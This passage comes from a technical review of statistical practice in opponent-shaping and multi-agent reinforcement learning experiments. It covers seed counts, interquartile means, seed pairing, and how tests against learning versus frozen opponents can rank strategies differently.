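3. Discard the lowest quarter and the highest quarter.
4. Average the half that remains.

On the Atari games, the interquartile mean had much narrower confidence intervals than the median and needed fewer runs to detect a given improvement. Because it leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, a few extreme games can't dominate it as they can an ordinary mean.

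In a single mixed-motive game, the extreme scores may be the result that matters. If two of 20 runs on the same Stag Hunt as before reach the stag equilibrium, the scores are eighteen 1s and two 4s. Step 3 removes the five lowest scores, which are all 1s, and the five highest, which are the two 4s and three more 1s. The ten remaining scores are all 1, so the interquartile mean is 1.00, while the ordinary mean is 1.30.

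| Runs reaching stag, out of 20 | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 2.20 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 15 | 3.25 | 4.00 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Under the interquartile mean, a method that reaches the stag equilibrium in a quarter of its runs scores the same as one that never does, and a shaper that fails in a quarter of its runs scores the same as one that never fails. Between those points, the interquartile mean rises twice as fast as the mean, so it exaggerates differences.

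A bootstrap interval does not show the problem. With two stag runs out of 20, a resample has an interquartile mean above 1 only if it contains at least six 4s, which happens in 1.1% of resamples. The 95% interval cuts off 2.5% at each end, so it runs from 1.00 to 1.00.

Pooling scores from several games can also remove a whole game from the average. If a paper covers four games with equal numbers of runs, and one game's scaled scores are all higher than those of the other three, step 3 removes all of that game's scores. With 26 Atari games, losing one matters less. Patterson and colleagues accordingly find the interquartile mean most useful across collections of environments, and report that its proponents intended it for that use.

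Agarwal and colleagues also recommend performance profiles, which suit clustered results better. A performance profile plots, for each score τ, the share of runs that score above τ. In the example with two stag runs, the curve stays at 10% from 1 to 4, so a reader can see both clusters and the size of the rarer one. For a single game with two outcomes, the success rate gives the same information in one number.

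### Repeating a five-seed comparison with 30 seeds

Patterson and colleagues advise against reporting standard errors and prefer that researchers choose a confidence level and report the corresponding confidence interval. They consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and warn that even 30 can be too few when the distribution is heavily skewed.

One case study repeated a published comparison of DDPG with a newer algorithm, SAC, using 30 runs per algorithm instead of the original five. The task was the same running task that Colas and colleagues used. When the repeat followed the published description, SAC's average was lower than in the original paper. Several examples in the code started with 10,000 random actions, which the paper did not mention. Adding these actions brought the average back to the published level, but the band around it was still wider than the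 published one.

The wider band is weak evidence of a problem, because in both experiments the band covered the full range from the worst run to the best, and that range grows with the number of runs. For normally distributed results, it averages 2.3 standard deviations with five runs and 4.1 with 30.

Patterson and colleagues came closest to the published curves by selecting the best five of their 30 seeds, which they call bad practice and did only to try to reproduce the curves. If results are normally distributed, this selection raises the average by about 1.4 standard deviations. The close match does not prove that the original team selected seeds, since five unselected runs can also score well by chance.

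The baseline's settings affected the conclusion more than the seeds did. With better settings, DDPG scored much higher than in the original paper. DDPG was competitive with SAC, and probably better, when neither algorithm had the initial random phase. Thirty runs with a badly tuned baseline would have made the estimate precise, but the comparison would still have been unfair.

Tuning can also favour the new method by chance. If ten settings are equally good and a researcher tries each with a few runs, the highest average will overstate that setting's true performance by about 1.5 standard errors. Patterson and colleagues recommend at least rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds and reporting only those runs. They point out that this still ignores uncertainty about which setting was best.

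### Seed counts in multi-agent papers

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) published between 2016 and 2022. One third of them gave no proper measure of uncertainty. The most common number of seeds on the two most popular benchmarks was five, used in 41.7% of cases on SMAC, a set of StarCraft battles, and 34.8% on MPE, a set of simple movement and communication tasks.

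The choice of tasks could also change a conclusion. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original SMAC data, which had five runs of each of four algorithms on 14 maps. QMIX did better than VDN over all 14 maps. The researchers then picked two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a selection typical of published papers. On those six, the two algorithms performed equally well and VDN learned faster. A shaping paper that reports three or four games leaves similar room for selection.

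Gorsane and colleagues recommend ten training runs, following Agarwal and colleagues. They also recommend 95% intervals for each task, and the interquartile mean with a stratified bootstrap across tasks. They argue that these tools fit cooperative games because all the agents share one return. In a mixed-motive game, each player has its own return, and averaging the players' returns can hide exploitation. An evaluation should therefore also report each player's return and the share of runs that reached each outcome.

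Gorsane and colleagues excluded mixed-motive papers from their survey and name this as a limitation, so the survey's percentages do not apply to shaping research. The number of seeds varies widely among individual papers from 2025 and 2026. The shaping papers of Garcia Segura, Lee and their colleagues used three to ten, while Corazza and colleagues, whose work is not about shaping, used 50.

A recent benchmark for mixed-motive games falls near the lower end. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, trained 16 algorithms in 20 environments under three reward settings, which varied how far each agent's reward depended on the others' payoffs. They used seven seeds for every combination, for a total of 6,720 training runs. Computing cost $10,500, or roughly $1.60 per run if training accounts for the whole bill. At that rate, fifty seeds per combination would have cost about $75,000.

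Pant and Yu thus used most of their budget to cover many environments and rewards, which helps to show whether a ranking changes with either. Seven seeds are less informative about any single combination. If 10% of runs reach an equilibrium, none of the seven would reach it nearly half the time.

To address clustering, they apply Hartigan's dip test before making certain claims about mechanisms. The test measures how far a set of results departs from the nearest distribution with a single peak. Their evaluation rules also call for reporting the share of results that remained finite numbers, so that diverged training runs stay visible.

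### Pairing seeds

Using the same seeds for both methods can make a comparison more precise without adding runs. Suppose a researcher trains methods A and B once with each of n seeds and takes the difference within each seed. Let σ_A and σ_B be the standard deviations of the two methods' results across seeds, and ρ the correlation between them. The variance of the average difference is

Var = (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)/n

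The last term is zero when the two methods use separate seeds. If the two standard deviations are equal, pairing multiplies the standard error by √(1 − ρ). This reduces the standard error by 68% when the correlation is 0.9 and by 29% when it is 0.5.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested seed pairing on a simulated economy with 100 households and a government that learns its tax policy. One version of the government could also pay a universal basic income. Sharma trained both versions with the same 22 seeds, for 44 runs in total, and repeated the comparison for three government objectives. The correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99.

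When the government aimed for both high output and low inequality, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, by an estimated 0.039. Treating the 44 runs as independent gave a 95% interval for the change of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. The paired analysis of the same runs gave the same estimate but an interval of −0.052 to −0.027. At the correlation of 0.963 here, the formula predicts an interval about one fifth as wide, close to the actual reduction.

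Sharma suggests that training settles into one of a few tax regimes, that the seed largely determines which one, and that adding a basic income only adjusts policy within that regime. The results for average output support this: with the same seed, the difference between the versions with and without a basic income was typically under 15% of the variation between seeds. For wealth inequality it was 50 to 70%, so the explanation fits that outcome less well.

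Shaping experiments often lack this stability, because a shaping method is meant to change which equilibrium the players reach. In Chicken, for example, a player ends with a payoff of about 3 or about 1. If each seed reaches the same equilibrium under the new algorithm as under the old one, the correlation is high and pairing reduces the standard error. If the two outcomes are unrelated, the correlation is zero. If the new algorithm reverses the outcome for every seed, the correlation is −1 and the standard error is √2 times as large as with separate seeds. A researcher who shares seeds in that case but analyses the runs as independent will report an interval that is too narrow.

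Pairing also has no benefit when a shaper reaches the stag equilibrium with every seed, because its results then do not vary and so cannot covary with the naive learner's. Pairing is more promising for comparing two versions of a shaper that both fail on some of the same seeds.

Sharma's statement that pairing loses nothing when the correlation is zero is true of the variance, but with few seeds pairing still widens the confidence interval. The t multiplier is 2.78 for five pairs and 2.31 for ten independent runs. Pairing narrows the interval on average only if the correlation exceeds about 0.3 with five seeds, or about 0.5 with three. With 22 seeds, the widening is negligible.

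A paired test can lose more statistical power when each run either succeeds or fails. Suppose a shaper succeeds with all five seeds and a baseline with none. Fisher's exact test for independent runs gives p = 0.008. An exact paired test gives p = 2/32, or 0.06, which is the probability that all five differences would point the same way by chance. With five seeds, that paired test can never reach the 0.05 threshold.

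Giving two programs the same seed also does not guarantee the same random events. Patterson and colleagues describe two agents with neural networks of different sizes. Setting up the larger network uses more random numbers, so the two random sequences no longer match by the time the program creates the environment. They fix this by giving the agent and the environment separate random number generators. In a shaping experiment, the opponent's initial policy should have its own generator too, so both methods face the same sequence of opponents.

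The seed-by-seed results show whether pairing worked, but a handful of seeds gives only a rough estimate of the correlation between paired results. For roughly normal results, an observed correlation of 0.9 over five seeds is compatible with a true value from 0.09 to 0.99. Researchers should therefore choose between the paired and independent analyses before seeing the results, because picking whichever gives the narrower interval afterwards raises the false-positive rate.

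## Experiments in which the opponent keeps learning

The most direct test of a shaper pairs it with an opponent that keeps learning while they play. The result depends on how long the opponent learns and whether it is still learning when researchers measure its return.

### Five pairs of small language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues used copies of Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters, as both players. One player, the naive learner, saw the rules and the result of the last round. It updated after every 20-round match, using PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how much a policy changes in one update. The other player, the shaper, also saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after a lifetime of five matches.

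In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets 0. They trained five separate pairs, one per seed. The shaper averaged 3.96 and its opponent 0.10, while two naive learners averaged 1.00 each.

These averages imply that the opponent cooperated in about 99.7% of rounds and the shaper in about 3%. With these payoffs, a player's average return is 1, plus 3 times the other player's cooperation rate, minus its own, so the two averages determine both rates.

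The opponent averaged 0.10, but always defecting would have guaranteed it at least 1, because defecting pays either 1 or 4. It was therefore not playing a best response. The shaper's score alone is enough to show this, because a shaper can average at most 3.67 against an opponent that averages 1. In Matching Pennies, the opponent similarly averaged −0.99, although choosing heads at random half the time would have given it an expected return of 0. For that game, the researchers had cut the naive learner's learning rate to a tenth of its usual value, because pairs of naive learners otherwise settled on deterministic play.

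The training curves suggest how a learner can end up below its guaranteed minimum. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper first cooperated less, then held its cooperation at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and then slowly withdrew it. By that stage the opponent had little to learn from, because it almost never tried defecting. Suppose its cooperation probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is its only parameter, and the shaper now always defects. The opponent's expected payoff is 1 − p, and the slope of that payoff in x is −p(1 − p). The slope is 100 times shallower at p = 0.9975 than at p = 0.5. With exact gradients and a small step size δ, the number of updates before the opponent cooperates only half the time is about

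(2x + 2 sinh x)/δ

This gives 13/δ updates from p = 0.9 but 411/δ from p = 0.9975. The opponent would escape in this simple model, but only after a long time.

The reported scores do not show whether the real opponent would escape, because they come from 100 games each pair played after training. Games of 50 and 100 rounds gave almost the same scores as games of 20, but neither player was learning in those either. A better test would freeze the shaper's parameters, let the opponent continue with PPO for many more updates, and track whether its return climbs back to 1. If it does, the shaper has exploited a delay in the opponent's learning; otherwise, it has found a lasting trap for that kind of learner. Running the same test with a newly initialised learner would show whether the trap depends on the opponent's training history. Training an exploiter to maximise its return against the frozen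 shaper would show how much return the opponent is giving up.

Garcia Segura and colleagues did vary the opponent's starting policy. They chose the letters that stood for the two actions so that the untrained model cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time on average, and trained new shapers against each version. The shapers averaged 3.99, 3.95 and 3.98. But the three opponents differed less in the response that an exploiting shaper depends on, which is cooperating again after a round in which the opponent cooperated and the other player defected. The initial probabilities of this response were 89%, 87% and 75%, if the letters in the paper's table follow the same order as in the prompts.

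The researchers also changed the shaper's settings between opponents. The parameter that limits its policy updates ranged from 0.0001 to 0.2 across the three. The experiment therefore shows that they could find a successful shaper for each opponent, a weaker result than one shaper succeeding against all three.

Rewording the prompt had larger effects. When the payoffs appeared as a table, the shaper averaged 3.50 and the opponent 0.53. When the actions appeared in reverse order, both players cooperated almost every time at first, and in some runs they never stopped. Adding a temporary reward for varied play brought the shaper's average to 3.99. In Chicken, one run in five still failed with this reward, and both players kept swerving.

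The same method can also produce cooperation if the shaper's payoffs favor it. When the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, all runs ended in mutual cooperation. The shaper averaged 5.88 and the opponent, whose payoffs had not changed, averaged 2.86.

### SHAPER against new learners

Khan and colleagues had earlier run a larger comparison. They fixed the parameters of their trained shapers and played them against new naive learners that used PPO. In the simple Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs from −3 to 0 that Foerster and colleagues used, SHAPER averaged −0.1 per round and the learner −2.8. The learner could have guaranteed itself at least −2 by always defecting. It updated after each of 100 matches of 100 rounds, so at least one kind of learner can stay below the payoff it could guarantee itself, even while it is learning.

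The main comparison used Coin Game and two gridworlds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma gridworld, players walk around an eight-by-eight grid and collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When one player hits the other with a beam, both receive Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, and the mix of coins each player holds sets its probability of cooperating. The baselines included M-FOS and the Good Shepherd, a shaper with no memory. Each cell in the table below gives the shaper's return per match, then the learner's. The M-FOS agents are those that Khan and colleagues trained by trying random perturbations of the parameters.

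| Game and shaper | Mean | Mean with longer lifetimes | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game: SHAPER | 4.63, −3.35 | 5.21, −4.84 | 3.46, −1.73 |
| Coin Game: M-FOS | 3.13, 2.27 | 3.12, 2.27 | 3.19, 3.28 |
| Coin Game: Good Shepherd | 5.44, −4.17 | 5.38, −3.31 | 4.48, −2.63 |
| Gridworld: SHAPER | 22.44, 21.49 | 21.94, 22.40 | 22.29, 21.99 |
| Gridworld: M-FOS | 15.49, 23.88 | 14.69, 24.93 | 10.47, 25.50 |
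| Gridworld: Good Shepherd | 16.16, 24.35 | 15.43, 25.43 | 15.24, 6.84 |

Two naive learners trained together averaged 0.47 and 0.26 in Coin Game, and 5.56 each in the gridworld. SHAPER thus exploited the learner in Coin Game but greatly raised both players' returns in the gridworld. In the first 20 matches of a lifetime in the gridworld, SHAPER picked up almost all the coins, especially the "defect" ones, which left the learner mostly "cooperate" coins to learn with. This helps to explain the higher returns.

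The ranking of methods depends on whether we compare the agent's own return or the two players' total. In Coin Game, SHAPER's own return was 1.50 higher than M-FOS's, but the two players' total was 5.40 with M-FOS and 1.28 with SHAPER.

Khan and colleagues do not state how many independently trained shapers they used for the 100 seeds in this comparison. For the simple matrix games, they say that the spread is over 20 randomised opponents, and several of their other figures use five seeds. The computing required also makes 100 shapers per method unlikely. Training one shaper on the gridworld took about five days on eight GPUs, so training 100 would have occupied all 64 of the researchers' GPUs for about two months per method. The 100 seeds are therefore probably 100 learners that met one or a few trained shapers, and the stated spread reflects little or none of the variation between shaper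 training runs.

The learners always used PPO and started from a new random policy each time. Khan and colleagues included the learner's learning rate in their hyperparameter search, trying values from 0.0025 to 1, and they report the best settings. This is a reasonable way to find conditions in which shaping works, but it selects a learning rate that favours the shaper, and the results do not show how performance changes at other rates.

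### Giving the learner more time

Khan and colleagues also tested whether the learner would recover if it had longer to adapt. They extended lifetimes to 5,000 matches in Coin Game and to 1,000 in the gridworlds, where training lifetimes had lasted 500.

The Coin Game learner's average return fell from −3.35 to −4.84 against SHAPER but rose slightly against the Good Shepherd, from −4.17 to −3.31. In the Prisoner's Dilemma gridworld, the learner's average return against SHAPER rose by 0.91 and ended slightly above SHAPER's own.

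This is the closest published result to the test that the language-model experiment lacks, but using Coin Game makes the result harder to interpret. No simple strategy guarantees a Coin Game player a minimum return, because the other player can always take its coins. A learner that averages −4.84 may be stuck with a poor policy, or it may be doing nearly as well as anyone could against a player that reaches most coins first. Training an exploiter against the frozen shaper could distinguish these cases.

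Some of the extended results may also not be new measurements. In the Matching Pennies gridworld, every mean is the same as in the main comparison. In the Prisoner's Dilemma gridworld, the means for SHAPER and M-FOS changed, but the standard deviations of their returns stayed at exactly 1.12 and 1.28. The Coin Game figures changed more, so they are better evidence that a longer test took place.

### Means and medians that cannot describe the same results

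In the gridworld, M-FOS has a mean return of 15.49 with a stated standard deviation of 1.28, but a median of 10.47. No set of results can have these three values. For any distribution with mean μ, median m and standard deviation σ,

|μ − m| ≤ E|X − m| ≤ E|X − μ| ≤ σ

The first step holds because the size of an average difference cannot exceed the average size of the differences. The second holds because the median is the point with the smallest average distance to the results. The third holds because an average distance cannot exceed the square root of the average squared distance. Here the mean and the median are 5.02 apart, almost four times the stated standard deviation.

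A wrong label could explain part of the conflict. If 1.28 were a standard error over 100 results, the standard deviation would be 12.8, which is large enough. But the table of medians gives a standard error of 0.35 for the same entry, which implies a standard deviation of 3.5, and that is too small. The two tables therefore probably summarise different samples, such as different evaluations or different parts of the lifetime, unless the table of medians is also mislabelled.

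The learner that faced the Good Shepherd has a mean return of 24.35 and a median of 6.84, a gap of 17.51. Relabelling the stated 0.83 as a standard error cannot explain this gap, because it gives a standard deviation of only 8.3, and a mean and median cannot differ by more than one standard deviation. The median may be a misprint, since it is close to the 6.89 listed for a learner in another row.

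The version Khan and colleagues published in the AAMAS 2024 proceedings does not resolve the conflict. It gives the same means and also labels the spread as a standard deviation across 100 seeds, but omits the medians.

Among the shapers, SHAPER has the highest return in the Prisoner's Dilemma gridworld and the Good Shepherd has the highest in Coin Game, by both the mean and the median. Other conclusions are less secure. SHAPER's lead over M-FOS in Coin Game shrinks from 1.50 by the mean to 0.27 by the median. In the Matching Pennies gridworld, SHAPER leads M-FOS by the mean, 0.14 to 0.11, but trails it by the median, 0.09 to 0.11.

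### Mixing naive learners with other shapers

Khan and colleagues also trained a version of M-FOS by reinforcement learning, and it did much worse in the Prisoner's Dilemma gridworld, averaging 7.42. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients*, offer an explanation. A naive learner usually plays a batch of B games in parallel and averages what it learns from them. A single action by the shaper therefore has only a small effect on the learner's next update, but that update then affects all B games. Their method, COALA-PG, weights an action in one game by

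(1/B) × (remaining reward in this match) + (average later reward over all B games)

and adds up these contributions over the batch. M-FOS leaves out the factor 1/B, so it gives the current match B times too much weight relative to later ones. With a large batch, the benefit of shaping almost disappears from the training signal.

Meulemans and colleagues tested the method on a Prisoner's Dilemma in five training runs with different seeds. Against naive learners only, COALA-PG agents learned extortion, getting the learners to cooperate on terms that favoured the shaper. M-FOS agents defected from the start and earned less. Within a lifetime, the COALA-PG agents kept the learner's defection rate low at first and exploited the learner towards the end. A fixed lifetime encourages this timing, because the shaper loses nothing if the learner stops cooperating after the last match. Returns from the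 final matches may therefore overstate what the shaper could sustain.

The outcome changed when the training population included both naive learners and other COALA-PG agents. The COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other while still extorting the naive learners. When Meulemans and colleagues removed the naive learners, the remaining agents ended up defecting against each other. The researchers found the same pattern over 32 seeds in a simpler version of the game, where they could calculate returns exactly. Each seed in such an experiment is one whole training population, so the agents within it are not independent results.

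The researchers also tested a frozen shaper against a new learner. LOLA agents that anticipated 20 steps of the opponent's learning scored poorly against each other. The researchers froze one of the resulting policies and trained a new naive learner against it. The learner accepted unfair cooperation, so the LOLA agents had scored poorly because both were extortionate, not because they defected unconditionally. This experiment used 64 seeds.

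In a harder game, two players harvest apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. COALA-PG agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning. The naive learners still earned more than they did against the baseline methods, because more apples grew. The researchers did not start the naive learners from random policies in this game, because learning would have been too slow.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) dropped the separate naive learners. Its agents were sequence models, which are networks that read the whole history of a match before each move. Each agent played half its matches against another learning agent and half against simple fixed policies chosen at random. The agent received no information about which kind of opponent it faced, so it had to work this out and adapt during the 100 rounds of the match.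 This made it a fast learner even while its parameters stayed fixed.

Over ten seeds, these agents learned to cooperate with each other under two learning algorithms. They learned to defect against each other when the researchers removed the fixed policies from training or told the agents whom they were facing.

Weis and colleagues then examined the process in stages. They trained an agent against the fixed policies alone, froze its parameters, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting how it adapted within a match. When two extorting agents trained against each other, both became more cooperative. In the extortion stage, the frozen agent could adapt only in its memory, so the result does not show whether it would have escaped extortion by updating its parameters. In the later stage, both agents could update their parameters, but both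 started as extorters.

Both studies make a score between two shapers harder to interpret, because the same algorithm can lead to cooperation or defection depending on which other agents were in the training population.

### Advantage Alignment

Advantage Alignment, a method from 2025, changes an ordinary policy-gradient update in a simple way. The advantage Aᵗ of an action at time t is how much better the action is for a player than that player's average in the same situation. Player i replaces its own advantage with

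Aᵢᵗ + βγ Σⱼ (Σₖ γ^(t−k) Aᵢᵏ) Aⱼᵗ

where j runs over the other players, k over earlier times, γ discounts rewards over time, and β sets the strength of the added term. If player i has done better than expected so far, the update favours actions that help the others. If it has done worse than expected, the update favours actions that hurt them. The method thus encourages reciprocity without second derivatives or a simulated opponent update. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, report that the original work derived this formula from the problem of controlling other players through their estimated action values, and proved that it preserves Nash equilibria.

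Duque and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulation in which five companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate damage and three investors decide which companies to fund. At the default settings, even very strong rewards for responsible investment barely changed the outcome, so they made climate spending 70 times as effective, which turned the simulation into a social dilemma. Over ten seeds, Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth with less climate spending than PPO, including versions of PPO with added rewards for responsible investment.

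These runs do not test shaping against an independent learner, because all the companies shared one set of parameters and all the investors shared another. Every company learned by the same rule and changed its policy at the same time, so none could learn a separate policy of taking advantage of the others' spending. The PPO baseline did not share parameters, because sharing made PPO worse. Using the better version of each method is a fair way to compare their performance, but the gap between them reflects both the difference in method and the difference in parameter sharing.

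The researchers' analysis also suggests a cause other than reciprocity. Early in training, the estimate of future reward tends to lag behind the improving policy, so players keep doing better than expected. The added term then acts like a bonus for the other players' success, and it fades as the estimates improve. This could move the players towards cooperation even if none of them influenced how another learned. PPO agents trained on the sum of all rewards did worse once there were more than two companies and two investors, so a constant bonus was not enough. Adding a temporary bonus to PPO would give a closer comparison.

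### More than two players

In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) extended SHAPER to groups of three, four and five players in four games, and compared it with LOLA and with groups of naive learners. The naive learners all used PPO with the same learning rate, and the tests used learners that the shaper had not played against. Each lifetime lasted 1,000 matches of 100 rounds, and the results cover five seeds.

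With three players, SHAPER exploited the others in every game. As the number of players grew, SHAPER and LOLA both stopped producing a higher total group return than naive learning. The paper's introduction says that shaping methods "consistently" raise group welfare, but its abstract and the caption of its main results figure both describe the decline.

Group welfare is also an indirect measure of shaping, because SHAPER trains only to raise its own return. A shaper that exploits four learners may be shaping them effectively while the group gains nothing. In the separate scores, SHAPER either earned about as much as its naive partners or exploited them heavily, most of all in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Snowdrift, a game in which one player has to clear a road that everyone uses.

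One shaper may struggle with several learners because it cannot always give each of them enough reason to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of Souly and colleagues, as in the two-player game of Foerster and colleagues, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives every other player 2. If the other learners do not react, a learner therefore again gains from cooperating only if this raises the shaper's probability of cooperating by more than one half. The shaper cannot give each of two learners that incentive regardless of what the other does, because if the first learner's cooperation raised the probability by more than one half and the second's then did the same, the total increase would exceed 1. The shaper can instead reward the learners only when both cooperate, but then neither has a reason to start alone.

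Adding players also changed the games themselves. In the Stag Hunt, each hunter loses 3 points and adds 6 to a pool that all N players share if enough of them hunt. When the hunt would succeed anyway, a hunter gets back only 6/N points from its own contribution, which is 2 points with three players and 1.2 with five. In the Tragedy of the Commons, a shared benefit requires three cooperators in both the four-player and the five-player version. Players who choose at random reach that number 31% of the time with four players and 50% with five. The experiment therefore shows that shaping helped less in these larger games, but not that the number of players itself was the cause.

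In the Prisoner's Dilemma, group welfare was highest when about a third of the players were shapers, and it fell when shapers were in the majority. In Snowdrift, group welfare rose with the number of shapers. Each group of shapers trained together from the start, so these results do not show how shapers would perform with others they had not trained with.

### How much the learning opponents varied

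A result against an opponent that uses one learning rule may depend on how fast the opponent learns or where it starts. Some experiments varied these conditions much more than others.

| Study | Algorithm of the learning opponent | Its learning rate | Its starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | PPO | one value per game | varied through the action letters |
| Khan and colleagues | PPO | chosen while tuning | new for each test |
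| Meulemans and colleagues | naive learners and other shapers | no separate scores in the main results | no separate scores in the main results |
| Weis and colleagues | two algorithms | no separate scores in the main results | no separate scores in the main results |
| Duque and colleagues | same as the shaper | same as the shaper | same as the shaper |
| Souly and colleagues | PPO | one value | learners the shaper had not met |

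The largest gap in these experiments is the opponent's learning rate. A shaper that has learned to build up cooperation for 50 matches and then exploit it may start exploiting too late against a learner that adapts ten times as fast, or too early against a slow one. Khan and colleagues argue that memory across matches should let a shaper adjust to such changes, but the only change of speed they tested was to stop the learner from updating. Testing a finished shaper against opponents at five learning rates, from a tenth to ten times the training value, would require no new shaper training. Running each test well beyond the length of the opponent's lifetime in training would also show whether faster learners escape exploitation or reach the same outcome sooner.

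## Experiments in which one or both policies are frozen

Testing against a frozen policy takes less compute and is easier to repeat, but it can reverse the ranking of two strategies. The strategy that gets the higher reward against a fixed opponent may get the lower reward against a learning opponent, because its actions affect what that opponent learns to do.

### Why the two kinds of test can disagree

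Suppose agent 1 keeps its parameters θ₁ fixed for K matches. If the opponent is frozen at θ₂, agent 1's expected return per match is

R_frozen = V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

If the opponent updates after each match by some rule U, its parameters in match k depend on earlier play, and the average is

R_learning = (1/K) Σₖ V₁(θ₁, θ₂(k)), where θ₂(k+1) = U(θ₂(k), θ₁)

A small change in θ₁ alters the return against the frozen opponent at the rate ∂V₁/∂θ₁. Against the learner, the rate in match k is

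∂V₁/∂θ₁ + (dθ₂(k)/dθ₁)ᵀ ∂V₁/∂θ₂

The added term, the effect of influence, multiplies how much agent 1's behaviour has changed the opponent's parameters by how much that change affects agent 1's return. It is zero when the opponent is frozen, so playing more matches cannot reveal it.

If a frozen opponent has memory, V₁ reflects how it reacts within a match, so an agent can score higher even in a frozen test by keeping a tit-for-tat player cooperative. If that memory persists from match to match, as SHAPER's does, its contents play the role of θ₂(k).

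A Prisoner's Dilemma shows how the rankings reverse. Let mutual cooperation pay 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Against a frozen opponent that always cooperates, always-defect earns 5 per round and tit-for-tat earns 3. Now let the opponent start as a cooperator and learn. Against tit-for-tat it has no reason to change, so tit-for-tat still averages 3. Against always-defect it turns to defection after m of 50 matches, and always-defect averages

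[5m + (50 − m)]/50 = 1 + 0.08m

This exceeds 3 only if m is greater than 25, so the ranking depends on how fast the opponent learns, as well as on the length of the test. Against a learner that starts defecting after ten matches, always-defect averages 3.67 in a 15-match test and 1.80 in a 50-match test. If only the final match were scored, it would get 1 in both.

The result also depends on the opponent's starting policy. When the simple learner described earlier, which has one parameter and follows exact gradients, makes one update of step size 1 per match, always-defect averages about 2.2 over 50 matches if the learner starts out cooperating 90% of the time. If the learner starts at 99.75%, it barely changes in that time, and always-defect averages 4.99.

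Testing against several frozen snapshots of the learner does not help. Suppose a snapshot cooperates with probability q in every round. Ignoring the first round, always-defect earns 1 + 4q per round on average, and tit-for-tat earns 1 + 3q − q². Always-defect therefore earns q + q² more against every snapshot with q > 0, yet it earns less than tit-for-tat over the learner's whole lifetime if the learner changes its policy early enough.

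### Regret and policy regret

The theory of online learning draws the same distinction. A player's regret is the difference between what it earned and what the best fixed alternative would have earned. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out a flaw in the usual definition. It scores the alternative against the opponent's actual behaviour, although an adaptive opponent would have responded differently to the alternative. They propose policy regret, which lets the opponent respond. Write fₜ for the loss in round t, which can depend on all of the player's actions X₁, …, Xₜ. Policy regret is then

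E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

Ordinary regret replaces fₜ(y, …, y) with fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y), which keeps the real history and changes only the current action.

In the example above, let the learner turn to defection after ten of 50 matches, and let each match last 20 rounds. Adding up the average return from each match gives three totals:

| Strategy and opponent | Total over 50 matches |
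|---|---|
| Always-defect against the learner | 90 |
| Tit-for-tat against the policies the learner used in those matches | 68 |
| Tit-for-tat against the learner from the start | 150 |

Always-defect has no ordinary regret, because no other strategy does better against the recorded policies, but its policy regret is at least 60. The difference between tit-for-tat's two totals, 82, is the value of its influence on the learner. Researchers can measure this value in a simulation by recording the learner's policies during one agent's lifetime, playing a second agent against the recording, and then playing the second agent against the live learner, reset to the same starting policy.

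Arora and colleagues also show that an algorithm can reach low ordinary regret by finding an action that provokes the opponent into imposing the maximum loss on all actions, and then repeating it, because no alternative then looks better. Always-defect does something similar when it turns a cooperator into a defector, against which defection is the best reply. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts.

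No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. In the proof by Arora and colleagues, the opponent picks an action that the player has some probability p of choosing first, and if the player does so, punishes it in every later round. The player expects to lose about p per round, while any other fixed action would have incurred no loss. A guarantee is possible if the opponent remembers only the last m rounds. The player then repeats each action for a block longer than m rounds and judges it by the block's average loss. For the standard problem of choosing among a fixed set of actions, this method keeps total policy regret over T rounds to the order of T^(2/3), so the average per round tends to zero as T grows.

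Learners trained by gradients have no such limit on memory, because the effect of early matches stays in their parameters. If a researcher tests two strategies in turn against the same learner, the first will have changed the learner before the second is tested. The researcher therefore needs to reset the learner between strategies.

### What a player can earn against a no-regret learner

A no-regret learner's average ordinary regret per round tends to zero. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) calculates how much another player can get against such a learner. Its benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can get by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a random one, when the opponent then chooses its best reply. If none of the learner's actions is dominated by its other actions, the other player can get arbitrarily close to this value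 in the long run. It plays the committed strategy, changed slightly so that the desired reply is strictly better than any other, and the learner can then choose other replies only rarely.

In a game of Chicken where going straight against a player who swerves earns 4, the Stackelberg value is 4. Against an opponent that always goes straight, the learner gets 1 for swerving and 0 for crashing, so a constant policy can approach the highest payoff in the game. A shaper's high return against a learner is therefore weak evidence that the shaper tracks the learner's progress, unless the paper also reports what always going straight would have earned.

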